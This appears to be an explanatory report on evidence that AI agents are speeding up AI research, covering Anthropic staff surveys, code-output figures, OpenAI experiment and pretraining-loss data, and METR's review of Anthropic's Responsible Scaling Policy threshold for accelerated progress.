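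Anthropic's staff surveys suggest a large increase. In an informal poll in spring 2026, 130 employees put the gain in their productivity from Mythos Preview at about 4 times on average. By October, staff responding with emoji in similar polls put the gain from the best internal model at about 12 times, close to Cotra's estimate. METR treated the October figure as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for problems including its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one.

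Even accurate productivity figures would leave the overall speed-up uncertain. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity uplift of roughly 40-fold, about ten times what its staff reported. This implies that progress grows with labour productivity to the power of 0.19. Greenblatt has suggested about 0.55. A 12-fold uplift would speed up progress 1.6 times with the first exponent and 3.9 times with the second.

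Measured output avoids some of the problems with surveys. Kwa started from Anthropic's report that each contributor merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and the rest of their work has not sped up, their total output under a standard economic model is √8, or about 2.8, times as large. This figure stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 over a wide range of assumptions about how easily code can replace other work. With Greenblatt's exponent, overall progress would be 1.8 times as fast.

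The main weakness is that the amount of code may overstate how much researchers accomplish. AI often writes more lines for the same function, and researchers may now write programs that nobody would have thought worth the effort before. If verbosity accounts for a factor of 1.8, Kwa's more detailed model gives a researcher uplift of 1.8 to 2.1, which corresponds to an overall speed-up of only 1.4 to 1.5. Kwa still thinks an uplift above 2 is likely.

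Code output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. It more than doubled in one quarter and then rose by 38% in the next. Help from AI was clearly increasing, but three quarterly readings are too few to tell whether it was increasing fast enough to compound.

### What OpenAI's data add

If AI agents have doubled Anthropic's pace, they should also have sped up a competitor with agents almost as good. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI's data on its own researchers count against METR's conclusion. Those researchers' use of AI has grown about tenfold since July, and the amount of code each contributor produces has also risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled out.

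One would expect this if compute for experiments, or the time needed to interpret them, had become the bottleneck. It is weaker evidence about overall progress, because AI could help researchers choose better experiments without increasing their number. The companies may also use their agents differently. Still, it is a reason not to treat code or tokens as a measure of research.

Another set of OpenAI data supports the opposite conclusion. The company published the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on text from its own codebase. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

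Again, the dispute is about whether this is a one-off gain. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. A new model in March 2026, internally called Spud, put that period's research to use all at once, and OpenAI could then scale up quickly with computing power it already had. gw treats this as the default explanation.

At the new rate, nine months of progress equals more than five years at the old one, so two years of delayed gains at the old rate would not account for it. But if pretraining had stalled, the old rate would have been unusually low and therefore a poor guide. If OpenAI is catching up, the loss should soon fall more slowly, once the backlog is used up, whereas the faster decline should continue if AI help is the main cause.

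Loss could also help to explain Mythos Preview. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. A sudden fall in loss at Mythos Preview would suggest a pretraining jump, while a smooth decline would suggest that most of the gain came later in training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December. The curve covers only one part of development, so it would not show a faster pace in reinforcement learning.

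### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress

Anthropic's decision about whether AI has dramatically accelerated progress depends on these estimates. This is a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages the risks of more capable models. Cotra describes two conditions for the threshold in the July 2026 version. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from compute or other inputs.

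Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a large speed-up from AI that fell short of doubling the pace of research. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

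METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

We can't tell from AECI whether the pace is more than twice the baseline. If we treat METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 as a range of probabilities, the chance that the ratio exceeds 2 is about 40%, before allowing for other analysis choices. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, but METR used the average from March 2024 to October 2025. Brinsa notes that part of this period may have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would make the ratio too high. Cotra nevertheless concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

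Counting expected progress lets the company act before the scores are conclusive. Cotra reports that in early November Anthropic stated in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, that it might imminently meet the threshold.

The policy's threshold does not distinguish a lasting faster pace from a compounding one, because it depends only on whether progress reaches twice the old rate. Anthropic gave METR forecasts for a future model, which might help tell the two apart, but redacted the details from the public report.
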